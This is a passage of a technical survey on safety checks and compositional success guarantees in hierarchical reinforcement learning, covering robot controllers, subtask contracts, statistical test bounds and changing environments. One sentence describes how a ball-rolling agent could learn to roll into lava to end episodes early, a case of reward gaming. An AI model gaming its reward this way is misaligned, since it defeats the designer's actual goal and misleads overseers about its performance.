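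The controller represents each safety rule as an equation. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle and is 1.5 metres away, the squared distance exceeds the square of the required distance by 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. The controller treats this surplus as an extra variable that must stay positive, and the smaller it gets, the more slowly the controller lets it shrink. The robot therefore slows as it approaches the limit but can still slide sideways around the obstacle. The required distance also includes room for braking. A robot closing in at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs an extra $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1$ metre.

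Guo and colleagues proved that if all robots start in safe positions and use this controller, none will ever collide. This holds even during training, because it doesn't depend on what the high-level policy has learned. The proof assumes continuous time, a known model of how each robot moves, and accurate positions and speeds for everything nearby. Each robot also needs enough freedom of movement. A robot on flat ground can satisfy at most two rules at their limits at once, so it may have no safe movement if it is hemmed in on three sides.

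Fewer than 2% of robots still broke a rule. Guo and colleagues attribute these violations to real controllers acting in discrete steps and to the robots tracking only their nearest neighbours. The table shows three of their six tasks. "Safe" is the percentage of robots that never broke a rule, and "success" is the percentage that also reached their goals.

| Task | Direct movement: safe / success | With projection: safe / success | With learned subgoals too: safe / success |
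|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over several goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Steering like a bicycle | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Simplified drones | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

Projection provided nearly all of the safety, but robots that avoided each other without a plan often got stuck. On the bicycle task, this made them succeed less often than robots with no safety control, but adding the learned subgoals raised their success rate above that of those robots.

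Fixing the lower level also keeps a parent's learning problem from changing while its children learn, a difficulty that Dietterich described. Training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a similar controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. But the controller is poorly suited to tasks where robots have to touch or carry things.

### What each kind of check guarantees, needs and costs

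The methods differ most in what happens before the agent has learned anything.

| Check | Protection during training | What the designer must supply | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocking (shield, projection) | from the first step, if the model is right | a safety rule and a model of what can happen | lost if the model is too cautious or the agent gets stuck |
| Reweighting options | partial, and weak until the safety estimates are accurate | the safety of single actions, and experience of each option | little or none in LogiCity |
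| Cost budget | none, or only on average once the cost estimates are accurate | a cost for each step and a limit | longer routes around hazards |
| Penalty | none | a penalty strength, and usually a cost for each step | severe if the penalty is too large |

If a single accident is unacceptable, only hard blocking is suitable, and the designer has to build the model it needs. A budget suits harm that builds up gradually, and a limit on the worst journeys is safer than a limit on the average. Reweighting is useful when the designer can judge single actions but cannot model their consequences, and occasional violations are tolerable. Penalties are the easiest to add, but the LogiCity and Q*bert results suggest that a designer may have to try many penalty strengths, with violations during each trial, before finding one that works.

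A designer can also combine an option-level check that steers the agent away from dangerous options with a hard filter on primitive actions that blocks any remaining dangerous moves. However, the filter may block the only move that lets an option continue. If a pedestrian stands in the road to the next intersection, the filter will hold the car in place, and an option that ends only at the intersection cannot finish. The option therefore needs a second termination condition, such as a time limit or a blocked road, so that the high-level policy can choose another route.

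## Deriving a guarantee for the whole task from its subtasks

A designer cannot tell from checks on single actions and subtasks alone how likely the agent is to complete the whole task. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), Neary, Verginis and colleagues showed how to calculate a minimum for this probability from separate tests of each subtask. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), Neary, Samyal and colleagues extended the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings and tested the reuse of subtasks in new environments.

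### A contract for each subtask

The method starts from options and gives each subtask $c$ a kind of contract with four terms: a set of entry states $I_c$, a set of exit states $F_c$, a time limit $T_c$ and a required success probability $p_c$. The agent may start the subtask only in an entry state. The subtask meets its contract if

$$\Pr(\text{reach } F_c \text{ within } T_c \text{ steps} \mid s) \ge p_c \quad \text{for every } s \in I_c$$

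The designer supplies the first three terms, and a program calculates the required probabilities. Any learning algorithm and any reward can be used, as long as the finished policy meets the contract.

A small high-level model combines the contracts. It has a goal state, a failure state, and a state for each group of environment states in which the agent can start the same subtasks. Calling subtask $c$ leads to the next group with probability $p_c$ and to the failure state otherwise. The model treats failure as final, even if the agent has only run out of time. The program uses this model to find the plan that is most likely to reach the goal.

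The model is valid only if the subtasks fit together. For any two subtasks, the exit states of one must either all be entry states of the other or have none in common with them:

$$F_i \subseteq I_j \quad \text{or} \quad F_i \cap I_j = \emptyset$$

The fuel version of the taxi problem shows what can go wrong without this rule. Suppose the designer tested Put only with at least nine units of fuel, which is enough for any drive between stands. Get ends as soon as the passenger is aboard, whatever the fuel level. If both subtasks succeeded in 99% of their tests, multiplying suggests an overall success rate of 0.98. But if 30% of successful pickups leave the taxi with less than nine units, the tests of Put do not apply to those journeys. In the worst case Put always fails on them, and the true rate is

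$$0.99 \times 0.70 \times 0.99 = 0.686$$

This pair of subtasks fails the rule because only some of Get's exit states are entry states for Put. The designer could require Get to end with nine units of fuel, which makes Get harder, or test Put with less fuel, which lowers Put's worst success rate. The designer could also insert Refuel between them, but Get must then leave enough fuel to reach the filling station, and with three subtasks at 0.99 each, the guarantee falls to 0.970.

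### Multiplying the probabilities

Neary and colleagues proved that if every subtask meets its contract, the agent completes the real task with at least the probability that the high-level model predicts. For $n$ subtasks in a fixed sequence, this means

$$\Pr(\text{whole task}) \ge p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The proof goes through the subtasks in order. When a subtask succeeds, the agent is in an exit state that the rule makes a valid entry state for the next subtask, which then succeeds with at least its required probability. Failures need not be independent, because each contract holds however the previous subtask ended. If the plan has several routes, the proof adds up their probabilities.

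If five subtasks each succeed with probability at least 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability at least $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$. To guarantee 0.95 overall, each of the five must succeed with probability at least $0.95^{1/5}$, or about 0.9898. The last column of the table below is rounded up.

| Subtasks in sequence | Whole task, if each succeeds with 0.99 | Needed from each for 0.95 overall |
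|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.9747 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.9898 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.9949 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.9975 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.9990 |

The subtasks need not all have the same requirement. If one of the five can only reach 0.97, the other four need about 0.995 each. If one can only reach 0.94, no improvement in the others will bring the product up to 0.95, so the agent needs another route.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly multiplies skills' learned values to plan sequences of 4 to 10 skills for a robot arm. The product can help a planner choose between plans, but it is a guarantee only if each factor is a proven minimum for every entry state.

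### Setting requirements, training and revising the plan

The program repeats four steps:

1. It finds the smallest set of required probabilities for which some plan reaches the overall target.
2. It picks the subtask that is furthest below its requirement and trains it for a fixed number of steps.
3. It runs the trained subtask from randomly chosen entry states and records the share of successes.
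4. It enters this estimate in the high-level model and calculates the requirements again.

The program never sets a requirement below what a subtask already achieves. Once a subtask has used up its training budget, the latest estimate of its success rate also becomes an upper limit on its requirement, so the program may have to choose a different route. The loop stops when the predicted success rate for the whole task reaches the target or when no plan can reach it. If no plan can, the designer can accept a lower target, allow more training or split the task differently.

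Neary and colleagues tested this in a labyrinth of rooms, some of which contained lava. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom left without touching lava, with a probability of at least 0.95. The labyrinth had 1,600 states, counting the direction the agent faced, and one action in ten had the effect of a different action. There were 12 subtasks for moving between rooms. Each round had 50,000 training steps and 300 test runs, and training on any one subtask was limited to 500,000 steps.

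The program first chose the shortest route, straight down through the lava rooms, and trained only the four subtasks on it. One of these had to succeed about 97% of the time but reached only 88% before its training budget ran out. After 800,000 steps in total, the program switched to a detour without lava. The detour used five other subtasks, each of which had to succeed 99% of the time, as in the calculation above. The whole run took about 1.5 million training steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop, and the whole system's measured success rate stayed close to the model's predictions.

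A flat agent with the same learning algorithm needed about 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues say this comparison is unfair because only the hierarchical agent knew the entry and exit states. The step counts also leave out the test runs, which must have numbered about 9,000.

The program made the same detour when the agent saw only images of its immediate surroundings. The lava subtask then reached 94%, but the predicted rate for the whole route was 91%, four points below the 95% target.

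In another version, the agent rolled a ball through a simulated labyrinth. It met the target after 450,000 steps, while a flat agent had not met it after 13 million. Each subtask's reward was more negative the further the ball was from the subtask's exit, so the agent might have learned to roll the ball into lava to end the episode early. Neary and colleagues added a penalty for touching lava to prevent this. Testing against the contract would have revealed such a policy, because it measures how often the ball reaches the exit, not how much reward the agent collects.

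### Reusing subtasks in a new labyrinth

A contract describes a subtask without reference to the task that calls it, so it can remain valid in another environment. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and gave each policy the agent's position relative to the start of the subtask. In the first labyrinth, the agent trained policies for three subtasks, for a total of 150,000 steps. In the second, it reused two of those policies and trained one more.

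In the fourth labyrinth, the agent had already learned every subtask it needed. The program found a plan and predicted that the plan would meet the 0.95 target before the agent had taken a step there. This prediction depends on the rooms working exactly as they did during the earlier tests.

### Learning a small model of each subtask

Neary and colleagues summarize each subtask in a single number. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) instead learn a small abstract model of each subtask together with its policy. A neural network groups a room's many states into a limited number of abstract states, and the program learns the probabilities of moving between them. The policy's only input is the abstract state, so the program can calculate exactly how well the policy performs in the abstract model. A planner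 then combines these results with the designer's map of the rooms.

Delgrange and colleagues' planner uses a separate success rate for each door through which the agent may enter. Suppose a policy for leaving by the right-hand door succeeds 99% of the time when the agent enters by the left door, but only 80% when it enters by the bottom one. A single contract covering both entrances could guarantee only 80%, so Neary and colleagues' method would need two subtasks to keep the 99% guarantee for the left door. But each rate in Delgrange and colleagues' planner is an average, not a minimum, over the states in which the agent may enter, which can differ in the positions of moving enemies, for example.

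The final version of the work, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025), limits the error of the abstract model for a single room. Let $V$ be the policy's value in the real room and $\bar V$ its value in the abstract model. Reaching the exit after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$, so both values lie between 0 and 1. Then

$$|V - \bar V| \le \frac{L}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)}$$

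where $L$ is the average mismatch between the real and the abstract transition probabilities, and $1/\xi$ is the average length of an episode.

In the experiments, this bound is too loose to guarantee anything. It limits the difference between two values that both lie between 0 and 1, so it is useful only if it is below 1. The estimated limits on $L$ were between 0.32 and 0.78, and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so the bound would be at least 0.32/0.01 = 32 even if an episode lasted a single step. With episodes of 100 steps, $L$ would have to be below 0.0001 for the bound to be useful.

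In the experiments, the agent had to cross a grid world or a map in the video game Doom while avoiding enemies. It learned four policies, one for each direction, and used them in every room.

| Environment | Reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
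| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 enemies | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 20 enemies | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

Delgrange and colleagues describe the predictions as consistent with the measurements. That is fair for Doom, where $L$ was also lower, but in the grid world with three lives the prediction was more than 40 times too high. The policies worked in some environments larger than the one they were trained in, but with 49 rooms and 47 enemies, the agent almost never reached the goal.

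### What 300 trials can establish

Neary and colleagues' theorem requires true success probabilities, but their program uses estimates from 300 trials. If none of the 300 trials fails, the standard binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 0.99. If three fail, the estimated rate is 0.99, but the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.974.

These uncertainties build up when the designer multiplies the subtasks' success rates. Suppose each of five subtasks fails three times in 300 trials, so the predicted success rate for the whole task is 0.951. To be 95% sure that all five minimum success rates hold at once, the designer can require 99% confidence in each. Each minimum is then about 0.967, and the guaranteed success rate for the whole task is only about 0.845.

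For a single task, testing the whole sequence takes fewer trials than testing each subtask separately. If 59 complete runs all succeed, the designer can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 0.95. Establishing the same guarantee through five separate contracts takes about 450 trials of each subtask without a failure, or 2,250 in total. Separate tests are worthwhile if the designer will reuse the subtasks, wants to know which one is weak, or cannot safely run the whole task.

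Training is also more likely to stop after lucky trials, because it stops as soon as the estimates are high enough. The designer should therefore run a fresh set of trials after training.

### Entry states that the tests miss

A subtask's guarantee must hold from its worst entry state, but trials from randomly chosen entry states measure its average success rate. Suppose a subtask always succeeds from nine of its ten entry states but only 90% of the time from the tenth, for an average of 99%. If the previous subtask always ends in that tenth state, the subtask succeeds only 90% of the time. A task made of five such subtasks, each starting in its worst entry state, would succeed only 59% of the time.

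In the grid labyrinth, a designer could test every entry state separately. This is impossible for the rolling ball, which can enter a room at infinitely many positions and speeds. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, especially for the ball, but found them good enough for choosing routes and deciding what to train.

Delgrange and colleagues face a related problem because they train a policy for each room separately, and the planner later determines how the agent enters the room. They proved that the error bound can extend to the whole task if training covers all the states the agent will visit. In the 2024 version, however, the bound can include a factor equal to the largest ratio between entry probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, that factor is almost 14,000.

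A mathematical proof can cover every entry state without testing any of them. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains a neural network for each subtask to serve as such a proof, called a certificate, and combines the subtasks into a policy for the whole task. Unlike running trials, this method requires a model of how the environment behaves.

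### When the environment changes

A certificate assigns a number to every state. To prove a success probability of $\rho$, the number must be at most 1 in the entry states and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in the unsafe ones. It must also fall on average at every step the agent takes from a state where it is below $1/(1-\rho)$, until the agent reaches its target. Because the number tends to fall, it is unlikely to rise from 1 to $1/(1-\rho)$, and the agent has at most a $1-\rho$ chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. For a success probability of 0.88, the number must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, in the unsafe states.

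Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, work out how much of the guarantee survives when part of the environment changes in an unknown way. If $m$ is the lowest value that the certificate assigns to any state in the changed region, the new guarantee is

$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If $m$ is below 1, no guarantee remains. In their example, a robot crosses a warehouse of nine rooms, and somebody spills water in one of them. A nearby trip between two other rooms had a guarantee of 0.88 and keeps 0.70, so $m$ is about 3.3. The robot's usual route runs through the wet room and loses its guarantee entirely. The program therefore looks for the route with the highest remaining product and finds one with

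$$0.88 \times 0.84 \times 0.75 \times 0.62 \approx 0.34$$

Updating the guarantees took about a thousandth of the computing time needed to recertify the subtasks. But the designer has to know which region has changed. If nobody notices the water, the old guarantee stays in use even though it no longer holds.

Subtasks can also change. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that various methods for combining skills assume that each skill stays fixed after training. If a designer retrains one subtask under Neary and colleagues' contracts, only that subtask needs new tests, because the other subtasks' contracts already cover every entry state. If the earlier tests covered only typical entry states, the designer also has to retest the next subtask, because the new policy may end in states that those tests didn't cover.

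### Hazards that the contract leaves out

In the labyrinth, an agent fails if it touches lava or runs out of time, and the contract does not distinguish between the two failures. A target of 0.95 would therefore allow the agent to touch lava in 5% of journeys. A designer who wants a stricter limit for lava can write a second contract. If the agent's probability of touching lava is at most 0.001 in each of five subtasks, from every entry state, the probability for the whole task is at most 0.005.

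*ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for checking systems with learned components, allows more detailed contracts. Each contract has an assumption and a guarantee that both apply to a whole run, so they can include conditions such as never slowing down. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, so the share of runs that satisfy it can overstate how often the system succeeds. Suppose a contract assumes a dry floor, and the floor is dry in 90% of runs. If a robot succeeds in 99% of dry runs and no wet ones, it satisfies the contract in 99.1% of runs but succeeds in only 89.1%. The designer therefore also has to check how often the assumption holds.

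A contract covers only the hazards its designer thought of. If a robot knocks over a shelf and still reaches the door in time, the trial counts as a success, and more trials will not reveal the problem. The designer has to add shelf damage to the list of failures, then either repeat the trials or rescore recordings of the old ones.
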